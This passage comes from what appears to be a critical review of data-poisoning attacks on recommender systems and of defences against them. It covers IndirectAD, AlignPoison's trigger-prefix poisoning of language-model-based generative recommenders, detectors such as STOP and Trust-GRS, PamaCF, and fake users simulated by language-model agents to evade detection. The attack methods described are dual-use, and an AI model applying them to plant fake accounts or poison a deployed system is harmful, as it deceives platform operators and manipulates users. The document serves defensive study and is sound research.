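$$\alpha L_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{trigger}}$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.5, so both items count equally. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on promoting the target directly. Mao and colleagues think the profiles transfer because all three victims learn from which items occur together, even though they process this information differently.

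Mao and colleagues used very few fake accounts, with ten on Amazon books, 15 on Steam and three on MovieLens-1M. Their budget was 0.1% of the half of the users they attacked with, or about 0.05% of all users.

On Amazon books, with an audience of similar readers, the hit ratios are all multiples of 1/1,050, so the audience apparently had 1,050 members. If so, IndirectAD with ten accounts put the target in the top 20 for 12 readers under WRMF and for eight each under ItemAE and Mult-VAE. RevAdv reached one reader under Mult-VAE and none under the other two models. With five accounts, IndirectAD reached four readers under WRMF, one under ItemAE and five under Mult-VAE. These are real gains for so few accounts, but a handful of readers could change the results.

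The MovieLens-1M result is weaker still. A single fake account raised WRMF's HR@20 from 5.82% to 6.20%, a gain of 0.38 percentage points. That is smaller than the 0.46-point gap between the model's score without an attack in this test and in the companion three-account test, where it was 5.36%.

The results for RevAdv and IndirectAD also differed between two tests with apparently the same settings. In the first, which targeted a random group of book readers under WRMF with ten fake accounts, RevAdv reached nobody and IndirectAD reached 0.40%. In the second, RevAdv reached 0.31% and IndirectAD 0.74%. When the second test used five accounts, RevAdv reached 0.15% and IndirectAD 0.19%, a gap smaller than the spread of IndirectAD's own result. The advantage of promoting a second item is therefore believable with ten accounts but doubtful with five.

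Mao and colleagues got part of the advantage without using optimization to select the trigger. Their simple rule picks the item whose rank among the intended audience is furthest above its rank among everyone else. With ten accounts and a WRMF victim, this gave an HR@20 of 0.53%, compared with 1.14% for the optimized choice. Testing all 20,679 books as possible triggers took 3.4 hours. Testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the hit ratio.

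### Why attacks change places between datasets

There is much more evidence for method transfer, because most papers retrain their attack on each of several datasets. An attack can work on all of them but rank lower against other attacks on some datasets than on others. The table ranks nine attacks by HR@50 with SGL as the victim model, using results from Wang and colleagues.

| Attack | Douban | Epinions | MovieLens-1M | Yelp |
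|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLeaR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A-hum | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| FedRecAttack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| GSPAttack | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| PoisonRec | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Random | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Bandwagon | 7 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| AUSH | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| DLAttack | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

AUSH ranks second on Yelp and eighth on Douban and Epinions. FedRecAttack ranks second on MovieLens-1M and last on Yelp. Some of these changes in rank mean very little, because the hit ratios on Yelp amount to about six users for CLeaR, five for AUSH and one for FedRecAttack. The gap between FedRecAttack and AUSH on Epinions is about 1,300 users, so that ordering is more meaningful.

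The 2026 results are similarly mixed. With SGL as the victim model, DADA ranked first among the seven existing learned attacks on MovieLens-1M, third on Gowalla and sixth on Amazon-book, where the top six were less than one user apart. AUSH came last on all three datasets by a wider margin.

RevAdv's strength doesn't simply rise or fall with a dataset's density, the share of possible interactions that actually occur, although density is a common explanation for such changes. In Xie and colleagues' versions of the data, RevAdv increased exposure under LightGCN by 18% on MovieLens-1M (density 1.17%), 67% on Gowalla (0.24%) and 8% on Amazon-book (0.06%). These datasets also differ in subject, number of users and catalogue size. Xie and colleagues found that extra fake accounts helped more on MovieLens-1M than on Gowalla and attributed this to Gowalla's larger catalogue, but they did not vary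 catalogue size by itself. None of these five studies tested the effect of density by deleting a growing share of one dataset's interactions and repeating the attack.

Popularity skew is another plausible explanation. If a few items get most of the clicks, a fake account that includes them can overlap with many real users, and an obscure target has to rise further in the rankings. The five studies don't isolate the effect of skew either. Skew would be harder to vary than density, because removing clicks on bestsellers also changes how much data the recommender has about each user.

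The choice of target items can change how attacks rank within a single dataset. Xie and colleagues compared five gradient attacks on MovieLens-1M with a LightGCN victim. DDSP was the strongest and RevAdv the weakest when the targets were popular, but their positions reversed when the targets were unpopular. The gap between the two shrank from about 92 users to four, so the reversal itself could be chance, but the loss of DDSP's large lead probably isn't.

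The strength of an attack also depends on the length of the fake profiles. Xie and colleagues varied this from half to four times the average length of a real profile, and found that longer profiles strengthened the attacks up to a point and then weakened them. Real profiles average 38 items on MovieLens-1M, 33 on Gowalla and 57 on Amazon-book, so the usual limit on fake profile length may suit an attack better on one dataset than on another.

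### AlignPoison and recommenders that write identifiers

Attack methods are much harder to transfer to a recommender that works differently. The models discussed so far score each item. A generative recommender instead gives each item an identifier made of a few codes, which a separate model derives from the item's description, images or video. A language model then takes a user's history as a sequence of codes and generates the next item's identifier one code at a time.

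If the model gives a target's three successive codes probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole identifier has a probability of 0.18. If the first code's probability is only 0.01, the identifier's probability falls to 0.0045, and the search for likely identifiers may drop the item before reaching the second code. An attacker therefore has to create a context in which the model gives the first code a high enough probability for the search to keep it.

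*AlignPoison* (October 2026) uses fake histories that each consist of a short prefix, a popular item called the trigger, and then an obscure target item. The attack aims to have the target recommended only to people whose latest choice was the trigger, a narrower aim than in most earlier attacks. The attacker cannot see the model or real users' histories and chooses the prefixes by querying the recommender.

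A prefix $Q$ is useful if the clean model already ranks the trigger highly after it, and if the prefix's items often appear in recommendations, a sign that they are popular. The attack combines these signals into a score $U(Q)$ and picks prefixes with probability

$$\pi(Q) = \frac{e^{U(Q)/\alpha}}{\sum_{Q'} e^{U(Q')/\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how widely the attacker spreads the fake histories, and is unrelated to IndirectAD's $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, prefixes scoring 0.9 and 0.4 would get 73% and 27% of the histories. A smaller $\alpha$ would give the higher-scoring prefix an even larger share.

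The experiments used two sets of Amazon products and MicroLens, a dataset of short videos. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the share of test histories with the target in the top 10. All test histories end with the trigger, and fake histories make up 1% of the training data. Each cell gives the result first without and then with the trigger placed before the target.

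| Items before the target | Industrial products | Office products | MicroLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 / 43.3 | 0.0 / 33.5 | 1.3 / 9.8 |
| Popular | 3.2 / 24.0 | 1.1 / 5.0 | 0.4 / 5.8 |
| Often chosen with the target | 1.5 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 6.0 | 0.2 / 5.0 |
| Chosen by DDSP | 2.1 / 43.9 | 0.3 / 11.9 | 0.2 / 6.9 |
| Chosen by AlignPoison | – / 52.4 | – / 33.9 | – / 23.0 |

The older methods barely worked without the trigger, but adding it to random profiles made them highly effective on the two product datasets. AlignPoison's chosen prefixes beat random ones by 9 percentage points on industrial products and 13 on MicroLens, but by only 0.4 on office products. With half as many fake histories, they led by at least 6 points on all three datasets. The percentages in this test are far higher than the hit ratios elsewhere because the test covers only people who have just chosen the trigger.

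Some of the figures should be read with caution. With the trigger, the results for popular and co-occurring items on the industrial data are all multiples of 1/75, as if the test set contained 75 histories. Most of the other results on that data are not, although the paper describes a single test set for all methods. On the same data, DDSP's results with the trigger are also exactly 0.6 points above those for random items for the top 10, 20 and 50 at both budgets, which would be strange for separately trained models.

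DDSP is the only older learned attack in the comparison. On the office and video data, it did worse than randomly chosen filler items when both attacks included the trigger. Its method of choosing fillers therefore did not transfer, though this may be partly because the adaptation replaces DDSP's optimised vectors with the nearest real items.

RevAdv, DADA and CLeaR would need larger changes. They optimise which items a fake account clicks but ignore the order, which made most of the difference in these experiments. Fake clicks also can't move the target's identifier closer to those of popular items, because the identifier comes from the item's content. An attacker could train a generative surrogate and optimise against it, but the model tested here has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight data-centre graphics cards. A search with 50 rounds, like Tang and colleagues' synthetic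 test, would repeat that training 50 times. PoisonRec fits the format better because it already builds ordered sequences and learns from the victim's recommendations, but it would also require repeated retraining.

AlignPoison avoids retraining during the search by querying the clean model. On MicroLens, with fake histories at 0.5%, a budget of 100 queries added 22.5 points, close to the 23.2 from the full set of candidate prefixes. The attack also worked with Llama 3.2 in place of Qwen2.5 as the language model, adding 18.7 points, compared with 13.6 for random prefixes. That test ran the attack again on the second model, so it doesn't show whether histories designed for one generative recommender would work on another.

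## How well fake profiles can be detected or neutralized

An operator who suspects poisoning can delete the fake accounts before training, or keep all the data and train the recommender so that a few false records have less influence. Federated servers can also filter the gradients they receive. Learned attacks might be harder to detect or neutralize, because their profiles don't follow a fixed rule that a defender can look for.

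Researchers score a detector on its detection rate, the share of fake accounts it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of real users it flags by mistake. False alarms matter a great deal because fake accounts are rare. For example, with 60 fake accounts and 5,950 real users, a detector that catches every fake account but has a 5% false alarm rate also flags about 298 real users, so about five out of six flagged accounts are real.

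### Looking for unusual accounts

Statistical detectors don't need examples of fake accounts. One of the best known uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how users' ratings vary together. Real tastes contribute to these patterns, but a profile full of random fillers contributes little, so the detector flags the accounts that contribute least. The method works less well if an attacker copies real histories or optimises the fillers to match real tastes.

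Some detectors are classifiers trained on accounts labelled as real or fake. DegreeSAD, for example, describes each account by the popularity of the items in its profile. A related method, FAP, starts with a few seed accounts and spreads suspicion through the user-item graph to the items they chose, then to other accounts that chose the same items. Operators rarely have reliable labels, so researchers usually create the fake examples with known attacks. A classifier trained this way may miss attacks that were not in its training data.

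### Rule-written and learned profiles under the same detectors

Many defence experiments can't show whether learned or heuristic profiles are harder to catch, because they test only one kind. Mu and colleagues tested twelve learned attacks and no heuristic ones, and Xie and colleagues also tested defences only against learned attacks. Feng, Yang and colleagues tested both kinds in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*. They ran five existing detectors and their own, STOP, on attacks they call highly concealed, which use few accounts and imitate real behaviour.

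The table shows detection rates on MovieLens-1M with about 60 fake accounts and randomly chosen targets. Each figure is an average over four profile lengths, from 20 to 50 ratings. CNN-BAG combines 15 neural networks, CoDetector uses user embeddings, and GAD is a graph network.

| Detector | Random | Bandwagon | RevAdv | AUSH | Leg-UP | CLeaR | Real users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
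| CNN-BAG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0–10% |
| CoDetector | 64% | 86% | 87% | 81% | 89% | 90% | 0.5–7.5% |
| DegreeSAD | 85% | 100% | 19% | 42% | 87% | 94% | 0–3.4% |
| FAP | 82% | 96% | 35% | 100% | 88% | 89% | 0.1–5.2% |
| GAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 60% | 99% | 1.7–8.8% |
| STOP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Averaged over the five existing detectors, the detection rate was 91% for the two heuristic attacks and 83% for the four learned ones. The order reversed when the attackers promoted unpopular items instead, with 82% for the heuristic attacks and 93% for the learned ones. DegreeSAD's detection rate for RevAdv rose from 19% to 100%. The choice of target affected detection more than whether the attack was heuristic or learned.

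The Leg-UP results need checking. For all five existing detectors and all three attack sizes, the detection rates with random targets are identical on MovieLens-1M and on FilmTrust, a much smaller dataset. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce 15 matching pairs, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The reversal remains when the Leg-UP results are excluded.

False alarms are a problem for several of these detectors. CNN-BAG caught all 60 random profiles, but it also flagged about 595 real users.

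### How few accounts STOP can find

STOP links users who have rated at least ten of the same items, then filters out users and links that it considers unlikely to help identify an attack. It turns each remaining account into a point and expects ordinary accounts to lie between two spheres with the same centre. An account at distance $d$ from the centre gets the score

$$s = (d - r_{\max})(d - r_{\min})$$

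where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the radii of the spheres. STOP flags accounts with positive scores. If the radii are 1 and 3, an account at distance 2 scores −1 and passes. An account at distance 4 scores 3, and one at distance 0.5 scores 1.25, so STOP flags both. The inner sphere is there to catch accounts that are suspiciously typical.

Feng and colleagues then reduced the number of fake accounts on Douban to see when STOP fails. With six accounts, STOP missed all of RevAdv's but caught those of the other attacks. With three, it also missed the random, bandwagon and CLeaR accounts, but still caught those of AUSH and Leg-UP. The profiles it missed included both heuristic and learned ones.

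Feng and colleagues conclude that such small attacks do little damage. But the hit ratio in this test measures how well the model recommends items that users actually chose, and an attack can promote its target without lowering that score. IndirectAD, for example, got its target recommended to several readers with only five or ten accounts.

STOP's near-perfect scores also depend on settings that an operator would find hard to choose. In one test on MovieLens-1M, the detector caught 83% of the fake accounts when one threshold was 0.45 or less, and none when it was above 0.5. Feng and colleagues set it to 0.5. They could measure the effect of the threshold because they had created the fake accounts themselves, but an operator without labels could not tell which values work.

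Feng and colleagues also ran STOP on unlabelled data from Amazon, the review site Dianping and the retailer JD. In each of four samples of a million ratings, it flagged 10 or 11 accounts. One had given the highest rating to 14 of 22 books, often with a comment such as "I like this book", as many honest customers do. They acknowledge that there may be innocent explanations and that a final judgement would require evidence such as platform logs.

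### Trust-GRS: using how quickly the model learns each account

Trust-GRS, the defence by Mu and colleagues, needs no labels. It relies on their finding that training loss fell faster for fake users than for real ones under all nine attacks they examined on Douban. They suspect this happens because the fake accounts are few and resemble one another. The gap was larger when there were more fake accounts.

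Deleting the users with the lowest loss did not work well. After five passes through data poisoned by GOAT, the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss were all fake, but real users made up nearly a fifth of the lowest 5%. Some fake accounts always remained, the targets still reached users, and recommendation accuracy fell by up to 41%. Mu and colleagues also report that 65% of the lowest 10% were fake. At their usual 5% injection rate, fake accounts could fill at most 48% of that group, so this test must have used more fake data or counted it differently.

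Trust-GRS instead uses the lowest 0.5% as a suspect set to find the target items. It builds a graph of the suspects and their items, and scores the items with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages by their links. An item that many suspects share gets a high score, which the method rescales:

$$P_i = \frac{\text{PR}_i - \min \text{PR}}{\max \text{PR} - \min \text{PR}}$$

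If three items have PageRank scores of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02, their values of $P$ are 1, 0.11 and 0. Items outside the suspect set also get 0. With the threshold of 0.6 used in the main experiments, only the first item counts as fake.

Each user's probability of being fake is the average of $P$ over the items in their profile. Even an obvious fake can score low, since an account with five flagged targets and 90 ordinary fillers gets only 5/95, or about 0.05. The item scores therefore probably provide most of the protection, as in SIM, the defence proposed with CLeaR's follow-up.

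Finally, Trust-GRS retrains the recommender with less weight on suspect data. When a graph model averages the embeddings of a node's neighbours, it multiplies each contribution by the probability that the neighbour is real. A flagged item has a probability of 0 and passes nothing on. For contrastive models, the defence also changes how strongly training separates two users or items, by multiplying their similarity by

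$$f = q_1 q_2 + \beta\,\lvert q_1 - q_2 \rvert$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their probabilities of being real. With $\beta$ at 10, the factor is 1 for two real users, 10 for a real and a fake one, and 0 for two fakes. Training therefore pushes real and fake users apart much more strongly than it does two real users.

With LightGCN, Trust-GRS reduced target exposure in the top 50 to zero for all twelve attacks on all three datasets. PCA barely changed exposure, which was the same or slightly higher than with no defence in 19 of the 36 combinations of attack and dataset. AntiFU, which trains on known attacks, stopped the attack completely in 17 combinations but had no effect in some others, such as AUSH on Epinions. Trust-GRS also reduced exposure to zero for A-ra and CLeaR on four contrastive models, where hit ratios had been as high as 9.5%.

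Zero is the right result in this test because nobody saw the targets before the attack. But as with SIM, the test doesn't show whether the defence also suppresses legitimate items, such as a product that suddenly becomes popular with a group of similar customers.

### Fewer fake accounts and informed attackers

In their main experiments, Mu and colleagues always added fake accounts equal to 5% of users, five times the usual budget. On a dataset with 2,831 users, as in the CLeaR tests on Douban, that is about 142 fake accounts, so a suspect set of 15 can easily contain only fakes. With only three fake accounts, at least 11 of the 14 suspects would be real, and the items they share most might be popular films. A 1% budget would still provide enough fake accounts to fill the suspect set, but the difference in training loss would probably be smaller.

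Trust-GRS was less reliable against the strongest attacks. Without the threshold, it only reduced A-ra's hit ratio on MovieLens-1M from 0.24% to 0.21%, and CLeaR's from 0.29% to 0.22%. A threshold of 0.6 reduced both to zero. Lower thresholds also flag more honest data, and in the CLeaR tests they reduced recommendation accuracy by up to 31%. An operator would not know which items were targets, so they would have to choose the threshold without seeing whether the attack had stopped.

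None of these attacks was designed to evade Trust-GRS. Mu and colleagues suggest future work on attacks that reduce the difference between real and fake users. Until someone tests such an attack, the zeros show only that the defence works against attacks designed before it existed.

### Training a recommender to withstand poisoning

Adversarial training doesn't try to identify anyone. At each step, it slightly disturbs the embeddings in the direction that most increases the recommender's loss, then trains the model to do well both with and without the disturbance:

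$$\min_\Theta \; L(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta)$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the embeddings, $\Delta$ is the disturbance, $\epsilon$ is its maximum size and $\lambda$ sets its importance. Fake profiles also work by shifting embeddings, so a model that tolerates small shifts should be harder to poison.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, argue that the same disturbance is too large for some users and too small for others. Their method, PamaCF, sets a separate limit for each user $u$:

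$$\epsilon_u = \rho\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_u \rVert - m}{m}\right)$$

where $\lVert w_u \rVert$ is the length of the user's embedding, $m$ is the average length and $\rho$ sets the overall scale. With $\rho$ at 0.9 and an average length of 4, users with lengths of 2, 4 and 8 get limits of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.66.

They support this with proofs for a simplified recommender that has only one item. The proofs show that, after some ordinary training, one adversarial step lowers the error more than one ordinary step does, on both clean and poisoned data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the adversarial objective includes the ordinary loss twice. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the disturbance is zero, the step is twice as large, which would also lower the error more. In the paper's bounds, the disturbance multiplies the relevant term by only $1/(1 - \eta\lambda\epsilon/\lVert w_u \rVert)$,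 where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, a disturbance of 0.9 and an embedding length of 4, this factor is 1.002.

The experiments are more convincing and include both heuristic and learned attacks. The next table shows the percentage of users who had a target in their top 50 under matrix factorization, first on Gowalla and then on Yelp in each cell. GraphRfi is a graph-based detector that trains together with the recommender, and APR is adversarial training with the same limit for everyone.

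| Attack | No defence | GraphRfi | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 / 0.035 | 0.159 / 0.032 | 0.201 / 0.012 | 0.070 / 0.010 |
| Bandwagon | 0.120 / 0.073 | 0.154 / 0.058 | 0.184 / 0.057 | 0.064 / 0.028 |
| DLAttack | 0.201 / 0.223 | 0.174 / 0.200 | 0.034 / 0.185 | 0.021 / 0.135 |
| RevAdv | 0.246 / 0.153 | 0.206 / 0.129 | 0.261 / 0.098 | 0.079 / 0.045 |

PamaCF reduced exposure in all eight cases, by 58% on average for the heuristic attacks and 67% for the learned ones. Learned profiles were therefore no harder to neutralize. Ordinary adversarial training was less reliable and increased exposure under three of the four attacks on Gowalla.

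Zhang and colleagues say the detectors did best against random attacks, which resemble the detectors' training data, but GraphRfi's results don't support this. On both datasets in the table, GraphRfi reduced exposure by a larger proportion for the two learned attacks than for the random one, and on Gowalla it slightly increased the random attack's exposure. The paper also gives two figures for PamaCF's average improvement over the best competing defence, 44.92% in the introduction and 49.92% in the results. The individual improvements in its table average 48.9%.

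PamaCF also made recommendations more accurate. On clean Gowalla data, it raised the share of held-out items that appeared in users' top 20 recommendations from 11.35% to 13.48%. An operator could therefore use it without knowing whether an attack is under way. A detector, however, can only do harm on clean data, because any users it removes are real.

### SharpAP under three defences

In April 2026, Xie and colleagues tested newer attacks against PCA, PamaCF and APT, a form of adversarial training in which the operator adds fake users to make the model more robust. The table shows RevAdv's hit ratios on MovieLens-1M, converted to the number of users with at least one target item in their top 10. The attacker had about 60 fake accounts.

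| Victim and attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, RevAdv | 75 | 73 | 68 | 72 |
| BPR, RevAdv with SharpAP | 109 | 97 | 93 | 88 |
| LightGCN, RevAdv | 112 | 111 | 102 | 100 |
| LightGCN, RevAdv with SharpAP | 156 | 145 | 152 | 130 |

Every defence weakened the attack, but none came close to stopping it. Even under PamaCF, RevAdv with SharpAP reached more users than plain RevAdv did without any defence. Across all the attacks in this test, PamaCF lowered hit ratios by 3% to 19%, much less than in the paper that introduced it.

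The two studies' results are closer than those percentages suggest, because Zhang and colleagues used targets that nobody saw before the attack, while some targets in the 2026 test were already in people's lists. Based on the gains that Xie and colleagues report elsewhere, about 65 users of BPR and 92 of LightGCN would have seen a target without the attack. RevAdv with SharpAP therefore raised the number of BPR users who saw a target by about 44, and PamaCF lowered it by 21, or nearly half of the increase. On LightGCN, the attack added about 64 users and PamaCF reduced that by about 26. These estimates assume that PamaCF doesn't change how many people see the targets on clean data, which the experiment did not measure.

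Xie and colleagues also plotted user embeddings from LightGCN and found that RevAdv's fake accounts formed tight clusters, while SharpAP's were spread among real users. They interpret this as a sign that SharpAP is better at avoiding detection. But PCA, the only one of the three defences that is a detector, reduced the hit ratio on LightGCN by 1% for plain RevAdv and 7% for the SharpAP version, so the accounts that looked better hidden in the plot were not harder for it to counter. The study didn't test heuristic attacks against the defences, so it can't show whether random profiles would have been easier to stop.

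### Fake users simulated by a language model

In a newer kind of attack, a language model plays each fake user. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls its version Agent4SR. The attack appeared at the WSDM conference in 2026 as AgentSA, in *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. It doesn't optimise against a surrogate or use the service's internal data, so it is neither clearly heuristic nor clearly learned.

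Gu and colleagues tested a learned attack, which adds simulated users, on three small Amazon datasets with 880 to 3,441 users. The fake accounts equaled 5% of users. Two detectors, FAP and a supervised method called BayesDetector, had lower precision (the share of flagged accounts that were fake) and lower recall (the detection rate, or share of fake accounts that were flagged) on the simulated users than on profiles from six heuristic attacks.

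This is evidence that simulated users are harder to catch than profiles written by the old rules, at least for these two detectors. The comparison included no learned attacks, so it doesn't show whether simulated users are also harder to catch than RevAdv's or AUSH's profiles. Some of the rules were also weak baselines. The segment attack, for example, used generally popular products instead of a chosen audience's favourites and gave all the other fillers the lowest rating, a pattern that few real customers share.

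The simulated users can also write reviews, but both detectors examined only ratings. Gu and colleagues did not study the detection of machine-written text, so an operator who also checked the reviews might detect fake profiles better than these results suggest.
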